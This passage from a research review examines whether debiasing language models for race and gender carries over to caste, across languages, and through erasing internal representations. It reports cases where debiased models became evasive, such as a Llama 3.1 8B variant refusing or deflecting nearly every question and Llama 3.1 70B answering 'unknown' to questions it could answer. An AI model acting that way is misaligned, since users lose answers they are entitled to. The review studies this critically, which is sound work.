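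Results varied widely around the average. BERT's score fell from 71 to 44 for religion but rose from 55 to 63 for age, and the French model CamemBERT went from 62 to 77 for disability. Some of this is noise, since the English disability category has only 60 sentence pairs and therefore a sampling error of about 13 points either way. The training may also have made the models' word predictions worse in general, which would move scores in every category toward 50, the result of random guessing. The models kept their scores on standard language tests, but the three English models, all BERT-type, were first trained further on each task, which could have repaired any damage.

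### Habits of answering also spread

An earlier study got much larger effects, but its design shows why large effects should be interpreted cautiously. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions. Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, used this idea to create training data for Llama 2. The prompts ask, for example, whether to collaborate with students from some group on a project, sometimes after a remark about good or bad past experience with such students. The model is trained to always favour contact, by answering yes to collaborating and no to avoiding.

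In one experiment, a model was trained on six categories, including age, ability and gender, and tested on seven others, including race, religion and socioeconomic class. Bias fell in all seven, in one case from 36% of answers to under 2%. But one of the seven consists of made-up words. A model can hardly have learned a prejudice against a group that doesn't exist, so the improvement there must come from a tendency to answer in favour of contact. The same tendency could explain the results for real groups.

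The model's results on BBQ, which tests for American stereotypes, fit this explanation. On the ambiguous questions, where guessing would get a third right, accuracy rose only from 36% to 43%. Accuracy fell slightly on age and disability, which the training data covered, and rose from 35% to 45% on nationality, which the data didn't cover. Because the gains had so little to do with which groups were in the training data, the training probably changed how the model answers in general.

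Positive contact is also one of five techniques from psychology that Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested in *Debias It Yourself*. The others include replacing a stereotype with a fairer statement and imagining someone who contradicts it. They turned each technique into three steps and taught it to models with worked examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning, or by having the model revise its first answer. When they used only gender examples, Llama 3.1 8B also became less biased in other categories, by up to 14.8 percent or percentage points (the paper uses both units).

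Fine-tuning may have contributed little to this effect. In the main tests, where the examples covered all the categories, fine-tuning alone brought Llama's CrowS-Pairs score only 0.7 points closer to 50, a change that chance could explain. Revision alone brought it 11.8 points closer, and the two together brought it 15.0 points closer. The revision instructions cover stereotypes of any kind, so revision could affect a new category even if nothing the model learned about gender in fine-tuning carried over to it.

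In a test of free writing, GPT-5.5 rated 50 completions for harm on a scale from 0 to 6, and for refusal or deflection on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | Refusal or deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning and revision, with a worked example | 0.04 | 1.90 |

The version of the model that showed almost no harm had also nearly stopped answering questions. Raj and colleagues point out that the model kept its reasoning ability, which counts against the idea that the method only suppresses output. But their reasoning tests cover common sense and school science, so a model that became evasive only when a question mentioned a social group would still do well on them. They say they can't tell whether the model now processes social cues differently or has just got better at producing answers that score well.

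### A smaller effect in generated code

Models also write programs that make decisions about people, and here the evidence for transfer is weaker. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, asked models to write functions that score job candidates, university applicants and patients. Their method, ProbeDebias, checks the reasoning that a model writes before the code. It adds the sentence "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes" and measures how surprising the model finds it:

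ℓ = −(1/*m*) × Σ log *p*(*qₜ* | reasoning, *q*₁ … *qₜ*₋₁),

where *q*₁ to *qₘ* are the tokens of the added sentence. A small adapter, trained on labelled examples, makes ℓ low for biased reasoning and high for the rest. If ℓ is low, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the reasoning and the first model writes its code from that.

The share of biased programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 58% to 9% on the original tasks, which involve gender, race, age, income and similar attributes. Sun and colleagues then applied the same detector, without retraining, to 32 tasks from another benchmark. The attributes in these tasks included religion, marital status, education and employment status, none of which the detector had been trained on. The share of biased programs fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%.

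The drop in effectiveness is very large, though a precise transfer ratio would be misleading because the two benchmarks measure bias differently. The second result may be due to chance, since 174 of 320 programs were biased instead of 192, and if the programs were independent, a gap that big would occur about 15% of the time with no real effect. The figure also combines familiar and unfamiliar attributes, so the effect on the unfamiliar ones alone could be even smaller.

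Even the success on the original tasks might not help with caste. The scoring there detects rules that name a sensitive attribute, such as a bonus for male applicants, so a program that gave extra points for certain surnames or postcodes would pass. The scoring would also count a program that correctly applied India's reservations as biased, because it treats any rule that distinguishes between groups as bias.

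### What these results imply for caste

None of the five studies includes caste, or any other ranked hereditary order, among its target categories. Socioeconomic status is the most similar category because it is ranked, but unlike caste, it can change during a person's life. HEIMAT moved four of its five models closer to balance on socioeconomic status. *Debias It Yourself* represents it only with occupations, such as lawyer, farmer and factory worker. Race and religion usually pass from parent to child, but neither is divided into a long series of ranks as caste is.

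These results make it somewhat likely that debiasing for race and gender reduces bias against *named* castes on tests that resemble the training. The ratios vary too much between categories and models to give a good estimate of how large the reduction would be. Nine of 35 scores in the HEIMAT experiment moved the wrong way, so debiasing might not reduce caste bias in a particular model.

Debiasing may also transfer less to caste than to the categories in these studies. Researchers call religion or nationality "unseen" when their own added training left it out, but the developers of Llama and Qwen had probably already trained these models to handle both carefully. A little extra training on gender may just reactivate the effects of that earlier training, and those effects would be weaker for caste if the developers never gave it the same attention. This is speculative because outsiders can't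 inspect the training data, and it doesn't apply to BERT, which had no such earlier training.

Models already in use offer a rough check. GPT-3.5 scored much worse on caste than on gender in tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, which suggests that work on gender did not fully carry over, though nobody knows what it would have scored without debiasing. Llama 2 Chat is more informative. In tests by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, it avoided named castes but still let surnames guide its answers, a combination that a general tendency toward caution could produce.

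Debiasing for race and gender could also carry over to caste only partly. Naik and colleagues varied both who was judging and who was judged, but none of these tests does. They would therefore miss a model that stopped describing Dalits as dirty but still rated a Dalit groom lower as a match for a Brahmin bride.

### Recognising a caste cue

A model can learn to answer "unknown" whenever a question asks which of two people is dirty or dishonest, just by recognising the type of question and without knowing anything about caste. This behaviour could carry over from questions about gender to questions about caste, left-handed people or invented tribes, and it would lower the bias score for all of them.

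To set caste aside in a real decision, a model has to treat the surname "Kamble", a vegetarian household or a father's trade as a cue that should not count. Even if it doesn't identify the cue as a sign of caste, the cue can still influence its decision, because it can associate a surname with a profession without linking either to caste. Several techniques in *Debias It Yourself* start by recognising that a stereotype is present, which a model may fail to do when it sees only two names and two CVs.

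Suppose a debiasing method removes a share *e* of the bias whenever the model recognises a cue, and that it recognises the cue with probability *r*. Then

remaining bias = (1 − *re*) × original bias.

With *e* at 0.9 and invented values of *r*, the results might look like this:

| Cue | Chance of recognition | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Dalit" | 95% | 15% |
| A surname | 40% | 64% |
| Diet or a father's trade | 10% | 91% |

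Debiasing that works only when caste is named would do well on a test that names it, but would change little for a recruiter whose applicants never state their caste. This problem is probably worse for caste than for gender, because models have shown more implied bias on caste and because a first name or pronoun usually reveals gender.

### An experiment to separate the two

A researcher could separate a habit of abstaining from real recognition by fine-tuning four copies of one open model on equal amounts of data:

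- The first learns from debiasing examples about gender and race, with every mention of caste and every Indian surname taken out.
- The second learns to answer "unknown" to ambiguous questions about invented groups.
- The third learns from debiasing examples about caste.
- The fourth learns from unrelated text, to show what fine-tuning does by itself.

All four copies should then be given the same tests, including some for which the two explanations predict different results. If the first copy improves on caste no more than the second, the training on gender and race has transferred only the habit. The third copy shows how much improvement on caste is possible, so it is a better baseline for measuring transfer than the improvement on gender.

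| Test | If the model learned to abstain | If it recognises caste and sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Named castes, with "unknown" as an option | Bias score falls | Bias score falls |
| The same questions, with the answer in the text | More wrong "unknown" answers | Accuracy stays the same |
| Equally qualified applicants with only surnames, and a forced choice | Upper-caste names still win | Choices become more even |
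| Who may use a Scheduled Caste quota | More evasive answers | Correct answers |

Both explanations predict the same result in the first row, which is the test that researchers run most often.

The forced choices could also help explain why a preference for upper-caste names shrinks. Before the test, the researcher asks the original model which community each surname suggests, leaving out names that several castes share. If the preference shrinks mainly for surnames that the model correctly links to a community, the model is probably detecting the cue and discounting it. If it shrinks equally for the other surnames, the training has more likely weakened an association that caste shares with race or gender, as the shared hypothesis predicts. The researcher would need about 135 independent questions for each copy of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in upper-caste choices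 from 80% to 65%.

The neuron method would be a quicker first test. Pan and colleagues needed less than half an hour to find the neurons for 45 questions. A researcher could write 15 more questions about whether *caste* influences problem-solving, leadership and so on, and check how many of the resulting neurons also appear in the sets for race and gender. Because these questions use the word "caste", the researcher would also have to check whether the same neurons respond when the surnames "Sharma" and "Kamble" are the only indication of caste in a prompt.

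## Whether debiasing in English carries over to other languages and other hierarchies

Most debiasing data is in English, but most Indians mainly speak other languages. A developer who fine-tunes a model on English examples is therefore relying on the change to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Konkani. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer for gender, race, religion and a few other categories in more than a dozen languages, but apparently not for caste.

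### How a change in English could reach Hindi or Tamil

A multilingual model processes every language with the same weights, and sentences that mean the same thing often produce similar activations. The contrast between high and low caste might therefore lie along much the same direction inside the model in English and in Hindi. Call the English direction *v* and the Hindi direction *u*, each with length 1. A researcher can find *v* from English text alone and subtract it from every activation *h*:

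*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

If a Hindi activation points along *u*, the share of it that remains along *u* afterwards is

1 − cos²φ,

where φ is the angle between *u* and *v*. If the cosine is 0.9, only 19% of the Hindi contrast is left. If it is 0.5, 75% is left, even though the English contrast has gone completely.

Fine-tuning a model on English examples can also change its output in Hindi, because it changes weights that the model uses for both languages. The effect is harder to predict in Hindi than in English, since the training may mostly change how the model handles English words.

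English writing about caste often uses broad terms such as "Dalit" and "Brahmin", while a Tamil speaker may name a particular jati. If the model learned its associations with that jati only from Tamil text, debiasing it on English examples may do nothing to correct them. And if the model handles Tamil poorly, its Tamil activations may not correspond to its English ones at all.

### Debiasing in English and testing elsewhere

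Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned four assistant models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on English data. They used three tests to measure American stereotypes in languages including French, Arabic, Korean and Maltese. Supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 sentences designed to counter bias lowered the bias scores on all three tests in nearly all cases. DPO on 1,100 pairs of answers lowered the scores on every test only for the two Aya models, which their developer had deliberately trained on 23 languages.

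After supervised fine-tuning, the models also got more questions wrong in the other languages and more often continued a text in the wrong language. In an example from a parallel experiment on toxicity, Llama 3.1's continuation of a German prompt was no longer toxic but had switched to another language.

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that a language benefits more if it makes up more of the pretraining data, which they estimated from its share of Common Crawl. Their evidence is mostly about toxicity, where they found moderate correlations (0.4 to 0.6) for every model except the Aya ones. For bias, the correlation was significant for only one model, perhaps because the test covered so few languages. These results don't establish that Tamil would benefit less than French, though that is a reasonable guess. The bias tests included no Indian language, and Hindi appeared only in the tests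 of toxicity and language ability.

*Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) compared three methods on XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model. The first fine-tunes the model on English Wikipedia text with group terms swapped. The second fine-tunes it with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The third, SentenceDebias, subtracts a bias direction found in English text, as in the formula above. The table shows how much each method reduced the study's bias score on translated American sentence pairs about gender, race, nationality and religion.

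| Language | Swapped terms | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |

On average, the two fine-tuning methods were a little under half as effective in the other languages as in English. SentenceDebias worked at least as well there as in English, and Zhou and Lu suggest that the languages share a bias direction. Thai makes up only about 0.4% of Common Crawl, so a shared direction would be encouraging for Indian languages.

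Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with the same method on Aya Expanse 8B in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*. They scored bias as the distance from a balanced 50% on sentence pairs about gender, race and religion, so 0 is best.

| Language | Before | SentenceDebias, original activations | SentenceDebias, joint space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
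| French | 16.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

Removing the English direction from the model's original activations barely reduced bias in the other languages. Peng and colleagues plotted 100 sentences in all four languages and found that they clustered by language instead of by meaning. To fix this, they used about 153,000 sentences from translated TED talks to train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each sentence's activations to 128 numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to reconstruct both the original sentence and its translation from the same 128 numbers, which pushed the languages into a joint space. Removing the English direction in that space reduced bias in all four languages.

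The two studies used different models, but their measures could also explain much of the disagreement. Zhou and Lu averaged the *size* of the gap between the two sentences in a pair, whichever the model preferred. Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 65 of 100 pairs, and debiasing shrinks every gap by 30%. Zhou and Lu's score would fall by about 30%, but Peng and colleagues' score would stay at 15, because the model would still prefer the same sentence in every pair. SentenceDebias may therefore have weakened XLM-RoBERTa's preferences without reversing many of them.

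The success in the joint space also calls for caution, because compressing a sentence to 128 numbers loses information, and a model that lost enough of it would choose at random. Since the test used samples of 40 pairs and the score ignores direction, random choices would score about 4 to 6 on average, not 0. The German and Dutch scores are not far above that. The main comparison doesn't include a version that compresses the activations without debiasing them, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from compression. All four languages are also European and use the Latin alphabet, so the method may work less well for Tamil.

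Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing in the language people will use. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Debias*, offer some support for training in several languages at once. They swapped terms for gender, race and religion in Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For gender bias in Multilingual BERT, single-language swapping raised the average distance from 50 from 4.7 to 10.0, while multilingual swapping left it at 4.9. But in XLM-RoBERTa, single-language swapping reduced the distance from 7.0 to 3.2, while multilingual swapping reduced it only to 4.7. Combining the multilingual text with translated instructions gave the best results, 2.2 for Multilingual BERT and 2.0 for XLM-RoBERTa, though each model did best with a different training method.

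These studies mostly translated American stereotypes, so they show whether a model stops repeating those stereotypes in Thai or German, but not what happens to local prejudices. *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test written from scratch about stereotypes in Japan. Nine models that usually chose the unbiased answer on Japanese adaptations of English tests did so on only 13% to 33% of the new items. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because the team kept an item only if GPT-4o had chosen the biased answer, rewriting it up to three times if necessary. Still, independent Japanese annotators chose the unbiased answer 91% of the time, so the questions were not unreasonable.

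### Differences between languages in finished models

In *Safety Alignment Illusion*, Bhatnagar (2026) argues that English safety training didn't carry over to Bengali because models show more bias in Bengali than in English, though that conclusion may not follow. The evidence comes from INCLUDE, a test that covers caste, religion, region and other Indian categories in six languages. For each prompt, it compares how natural a stereotype and its opposite are according to the model. The average scores for six open models were 1.46 in Bengali, 1.41 in Hindi, 1.40 in English, 1.39 in Marathi, 1.38 in Tamil and 1.30 in Hinglish.

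These averages hardly support the argument, since English is third highest. Bhatnagar also reports that English differs significantly from every other language when the same prompts are compared, but the overall effect of language was very small (0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1). The score also counts a preference for the opposite of the stereotype as zero, so random preferences don't cancel out. If a model's preferences varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3.5, it would score 1.4 without leaning towards stereotypes. One of the six models was GPT-2, which had no safety training to transfer. In four commercial embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, the stereotypes were strongest in English.

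Other comparisons show larger gaps, though not always in the same direction. In tests by Tomar and colleagues, Gemma's bias score on ambiguous questions was 0.025 in English and 0.15 in Bengali. *SAFARI* (2026), a study of stereotypes in sub-Saharan Africa, covers more recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed 15.8% of Nigerian stereotypes in English and 30.2% in Hausa, while GPT-5.1 endorsed 7.8% in English and 16.8% in Hausa. All six models in the study endorsed more Nigerian stereotypes in Hausa than in English, but five of them endorsed slightly fewer Kenyan stereotypes in Swahili than in English.

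None of these three studies changed a model. A gap between languages could come from the pretraining text, from weak language ability or from safety training that covered only English. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test the same model in both languages before and after the safety training.

### Goan castes in English and Konkani

*AmchiBias* shows how easily a model's weak grasp of a language can be mistaken for fairness. Its 313 sentence pairs, 101 of them about caste, are in both English and Konkani, the official language of Goa. A typical pair is "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" and the same sentence about Gaudas, a lower-ranked community. The researchers generated candidate stereotypes with GPT-4o-mini and kept those that at least two of three Goan annotators recognised.

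The caste columns give the percentage of pairs in which a model preferred the stereotyped sentence, and the language columns show how often it preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. A model choosing at random would score about 50 on both.

| Model | Caste, English | Caste, Konkani | Language, English | Language, Konkani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 54.5 | 55.4 | 76.4 | 43.5 |
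| XLM-RoBERTa | 60.4 | 62.4 | 82.4 | 52.7 |
| MuRIL | 67.3 | 51.5 | 94.6 | 79.9 |
| IndicBERT v1 | 53.5 | 43.6 | 88.6 | 83.1 |
| IndicBERT v2 | 60.4 | 44.6 | 93.0 | 91.4 |

MuRIL and the two versions of IndicBERT were built for Indian languages. All three scored lower on caste in Konkani than in English, and with 101 pairs, none of their Konkani scores can be distinguished from 50. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the models were fair in Konkani.

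A simple model shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose a model has learned something about the groups in a share *k* of the pairs and picks the stereotype in *p*% of those. In the remaining pairs it guesses. Its score is then

50 + *k* × (*p* − 50).

If *p* is 80 and the model recognizes the groups in every pair, it scores 80. If it recognizes them in a fifth of the pairs, it scores 56, which a test of this size can't reliably distinguish from 50. The prejudice about the groups it recognizes is equally strong in both cases.

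A model may lack this knowledge because it processes the language poorly. Multilingual BERT did no better than chance at telling meaningful Konkani from nonsense. MuRIL did better, although its Konkani training data included a collection of only 46 documents. IndicBERT v1 can't process some of the names correctly because its tokenizer drops vowel signs and loses three of the five syllables in the Konkani word for a fisherman.

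IndicBERT v2, by contrast, handles Konkani well, so *AmchiBias* attributes its low bias scores to missing knowledge of Goan society. For example, a model that learned about caste mostly from Hindi text may not connect *Bamon* with Brahmin. In English, MuRIL and IndicBERT v2 showed less bias about groups known only in Goa than about groups known across India, by 16 and 20 points respectively. But local names can't fully explain why caste bias differs between the two languages, because the English sentences also use names such as Chardo. Perhaps the model recognises a name in Latin letters but not in Devanagari, the script of the Konkani sentences.

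A high score can also be misleading. XLM-RoBERTa's Konkani caste score of 62.4 was the only one significantly above 50, yet the model could barely distinguish meaningful Konkani from nonsense. The scoring doesn't correct for how common each caste name is, which may explain the result.

Fine-tuning a model in English can make it worse at other languages. If a model's caste bias score in Konkani fell from 60 to 50 after debiasing in English, it might have become fairer, or it might just have become worse at Konkani. Researchers should therefore report scores for the model's ability in the language before and after training, and test whether it can identify what each caste name refers to.

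### Other ranked orders

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measured a model's bias before and after an intervention for biases involving Japan's burakumin (descendants of outcaste communities), China's household registration system (which separates rural from urban residents), or the osu (a hereditary outcast group among the Igbo of Nigeria). Such studies may exist in Japanese or Chinese. The closest results concern other kinds of discrimination in China and judgments about social rank in Japan.

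Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, tried to reduce regional, ethnic and occupational prejudice of the kinds found in China. Their 3,000 to 4,000 examples were in English, and AI models wrote them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes four answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score was

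*R* = (*w*₁ × fairness + *w*₂ × quality) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂),

where fairness is the probability that a trained classifier gives to the answer being neutral, and quality combines relevance, length, fluency and similar measures. Over the course of training, the weight on fairness rose from a third of the total to nearly two-thirds.

Deng and Ji report a significant fall in bias with no loss of fluency or informativeness. This suggests that fine-tuning can target prejudices absent from the American tests, at least in English. But the classifier labelled 99.7% of its validation examples correctly, so the neutral and discriminatory examples were probably easy to tell apart. A model rewarded by it could learn to avoid obvious insults and still rank people by province or occupation when it has to choose between them.

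The Japanese study, *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025), tested rank more directly, with paired questions about age, gender and hierarchy. In one hierarchy question, Sato finished only high school while Suzuki graduated from a prestigious university. A model asked who is in the superior position should answer "unknown". In the matching question, Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters the meeting room, which by Japanese custom indicates that Sato is the superior.

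Researchers fine-tuned Swallow 70B, a Japanese version of Llama, on 7,410 BBQ questions about disability, nationality, appearance and religion. The number of questions matches the English original, so this was probably also a test of transfer from English to Japanese. Bias fell on the Japanese questions, but so did accuracy on the questions about custom. The results after fine-tuning combine all three categories of Japanese questions, so they don't show how much bias about hierarchy changed.

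The experiments with prompts suggest a reason for the loss. Llama 3.1 70B mostly responded to an instruction to remove stereotypes by avoiding the subject. When asked to revise its answers this way, it chose "unknown" for 94% of the bias questions, up from 58%. But it also chose "unknown" for 84% of the questions about custom, up from 25%, although that was the right answer to only about 2% of them.

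Paired questions like these would work well for caste. One version could give only two surnames and ask which man ranks higher, so that "unknown" is correct. The other could say that a tea stall owner served one of the men in a separate cup kept for lower castes, and ask which man the owner treated as inferior.

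## Erasing caste from a model's internal representations

The most direct way to try to remove caste from a model is to edit its activations while it runs, without changing the training data or the weights. A researcher finds whatever in the activations differs between groups, deletes it, and checks whether a new classifier can still tell the groups apart.

### Finding and deleting the difference

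For caste, the procedure would have five steps:

1. Run the model on many texts about people of known caste and record an activation *h* for each.
2. Compute the overall average activation μ, and the average μ_g for each caste *g*.
3. Find perpendicular directions *v*₁ … *vₖ*, each of length 1, that cover all the differences μ_g − μ.
4. Whenever the model runs, replace *h* with *h*′ = *h* − Σ [(*h* − μ) · *vⱼ*] *vⱼ*.
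5. Train a new classifier to predict caste from *h*′, and test it on surnames that it hasn't seen.

After step 4, every caste has the same average, μ. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations, for any loss of the usual convex kind. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can do so. The LEACE method also rescales the activations before projecting, to equalise the averages with the smallest possible change.

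An older method, INLP, repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions the classifier uses. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

Editing one layer may not be enough, because later layers can rebuild the deleted information from whatever remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore edit every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have already changed. When they removed parts of speech from LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions made no difference. Erasing caste would probably increase the error much less, since far fewer sentences depend on caste than on grammar. Belrose and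 colleagues recommend testing the method on narrower concepts.

### Five castes, four directions

The averages of two groups differ along a single direction. The averages of *k* groups can differ along up to *k* − 1 directions, so those of the five broad caste groups can differ along up to four.

In this invented example, the averages differ along the direction from high to low caste and along a second direction, which might reflect occupation. Someone who thinks of caste as a single ranking might delete only the first.

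| Group | High-to-low, before | High-to-low, after | Second direction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Kshatriya | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaishya | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shudra | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Dalit | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The groups are still easy to tell apart along the second direction, but their order is scrambled, so a later layer can't recover the ranking with a linear function. Layers also compute nonlinear functions, though, and one that maps values near 3 to Brahmin and values near 1 to Dalit can restore the order.

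Deleting all four directions would equalise the five groups' averages, but not the averages of the jatis within each group. The averages of Telangana's 242 castes could differ along 241 independent directions. An activation in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, has 2,048 numbers, and the averages of India's thousands of jatis could differ along all 2,048 directions. Equalising them would then delete everything in the activation.

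Researchers also disagree about which castes count as upper. *Casteism in India, But not Racism* (Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) puts all four varnas in the upper group, including Shudras, while *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations* (Malik, Dev and colleagues, 2021) puts Shudras in the lower group. A direction found from the names "Brahmin" and "Dalit" might also miss the Goan terms in *AmchiBias*, such as *Bamon*.

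### What a new classifier can recover

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) is the best-known warning about this kind of debiasing. It examined two methods for removing gender from word embeddings. The first deleted the direction between "he" and "she" from words that should be neutral. The second trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender lean, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier predicted the lean correctly for 88.9% of words after the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% for ordinary embeddings.

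This is because most words kept their old neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Similarly, a surname such as Valmiki could move away from "Dalit" but stay close to other surnames that people associate with sanitation work.

Deleting more directions doesn't necessarily solve this. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended the projection method to several races and religions, using embeddings trained on American Reddit posts. It also tested whether professions that had leaned towards "Muslim" still had neighbours that leaned the same way. Deleting one direction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.77, and deleting a second lowered it to 0.72. Deleting a third made almost no difference.

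LEACE fixes part of the problem by guaranteeing that linear classifiers fail on the data used to fit it. But the guarantee wouldn't cover Gonen and Goldberg's test, which used a nonlinear classifier. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can make every nonlinear classifier fail without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

Erasure has another weakness that matters for a ranked order such as caste. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still be useful for ranking pairs even when the group averages are equal. Suppose that, after erasure, nine in ten applicants called Sharma score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while everyone called Kamble scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a model that picks the higher score would choose a Sharma over a Kamble 90% of the time.

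LEACE's test on hiring-related data shows how bias can return. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between the classifier's accuracy for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, so only about a third of the improvement remained. One possible reason is that erasure made the average activations equal for women and men overall, but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a stricter condition that applies within each category of the task. A recruiter comparing engineers would need something like this for caste, since the candidates all share a profession.

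### Caste in Indian word embeddings

Malik and colleagues tried to erase caste from Hindi word embeddings. Since castes don't come in natural pairs, they tried three ways of choosing which direction to remove. Two paired Ghasiya (a low-ranked caste) with either Desai (a surname they treat as upper-caste) or "pandit" (a Brahmin priest or scholar). The third used the main direction of variation in a list of high and low caste names. The table gives WEAT effect sizes, where 0 means no association.

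| Test | Original | Ghasiya–Desai | Ghasiya–pandit | List of castes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caste and occupations | 1.44 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| Caste and good or bad adjectives | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

The fall to 0.78 may overstate the edit's success, because "pandit" is also one of the seven upper-caste occupations in the test, so the edit directly moved one of the words used to score it. On the adjective lists, which don't include "pandit", the same edit reduced the effect by only 14%.

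Malik and colleagues didn't train a new classifier to recover caste from the edited embeddings, and they couldn't assess the effect on practical tasks because reliable Hindi datasets were scarce. For religion, they checked that the edited embeddings still connected mosques with Islam. They report no similar check for caste, so it is unclear whether the caste edit also removed facts.

Other studies of Indian embeddings are less informative about erasure. Kumar and colleagues measured caste bias in Hindi and Tamil but left debiasing to future work. In fastText embeddings, upper-caste terms were closer to pleasant words in both languages, with effect sizes of 1.52 and 1.84. But a Hindi word2vec embedding slightly associated lower castes with well-paid jobs (−0.38). *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (Bansal, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study they describe, debiased Hindi,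 Bengali and Telugu embeddings for gender rather than caste.

*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) found strong caste and religious biases in Hindi, but mostly no significant ones in English, Bengali, Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi or Telugu. There may have been little bias to erase in those languages, or the word lists may have failed to detect it. When Malik and colleagues translated an English list of adjectives into Hindi, the caste effect was 0.72, less than half the effect they measured with adjectives chosen for Hindi.

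Lists of caste names and adjectives also leave out differences in how people talk. Himal's *How caste pervades Southasian languages* describes caste-based dialects, or "castelects", in which even basic vocabulary can signal caste. A model could pick up these cues from an applicant's writing even after a researcher had erased every direction associated with surnames from its internal representations.

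### Switching off features

Instead of deleting directions that separate groups, a researcher can look for the parts of a model that produce the stereotype. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, did this in Gemma 2 9B for race, gender and education. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given word. The effect of a feature *f* on an answer *y* is

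effect = log *p*(*y* | *f* as normal) − log *p*(*y* | *f* set to 0).

They estimated this effect for each feature, a method they call attribution, and switched off the 100 with the largest effects in each layer. They also tried switching off the 100 features whose activity correlated most with a group. Pan and colleagues did roughly the reverse, amplifying neurons linked to unbiased answers.

The tests asked the model to label 400 first names and 41 professions. A debiased model should still recognise that a name is typical of a race or gender, but it shouldn't keep assigning "janitor" to one race. For race and gender, the bias score measures how far the profession labels are from an even split. For education, it measures how far the model's answers are from American statistics on workers' qualifications.

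| Features switched off | Change in bias | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | 94.9% to 92.9% |
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | 87.3% to 88.0% |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | Not applicable |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% | Not applicable |

The race result is encouraging, because the model became less stereotyped and could still recognise the names. In this report's terms, that is progress towards invariance, not removal. But although bias fell sharply for engineers and developers, it rose for janitors and carpenters. The attribution method also did little to reduce bias when the model was prompted to give the label before the word.

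The 75.5% increase for education occurred because the edited model started answering "Bachelor" for many jobs whatever they required, which put its answers further from the statistics. The model didn't become more prejudiced against less educated people. Shan and Mueller call this failure "prior collapse": without the features that distinguished the jobs, the model defaulted to a common answer. A caste edit could fail in the same way, leaving a model that assigns every unfamiliar surname to one large category.

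Many of the features they switched off responded to formal or technical language, not to words about race or gender. If the same is true of caste, the relevant features might respond to talk of merit or good families, and a search for features that respond to "Dalit" would miss them.

### A race subspace that depends on the prompt

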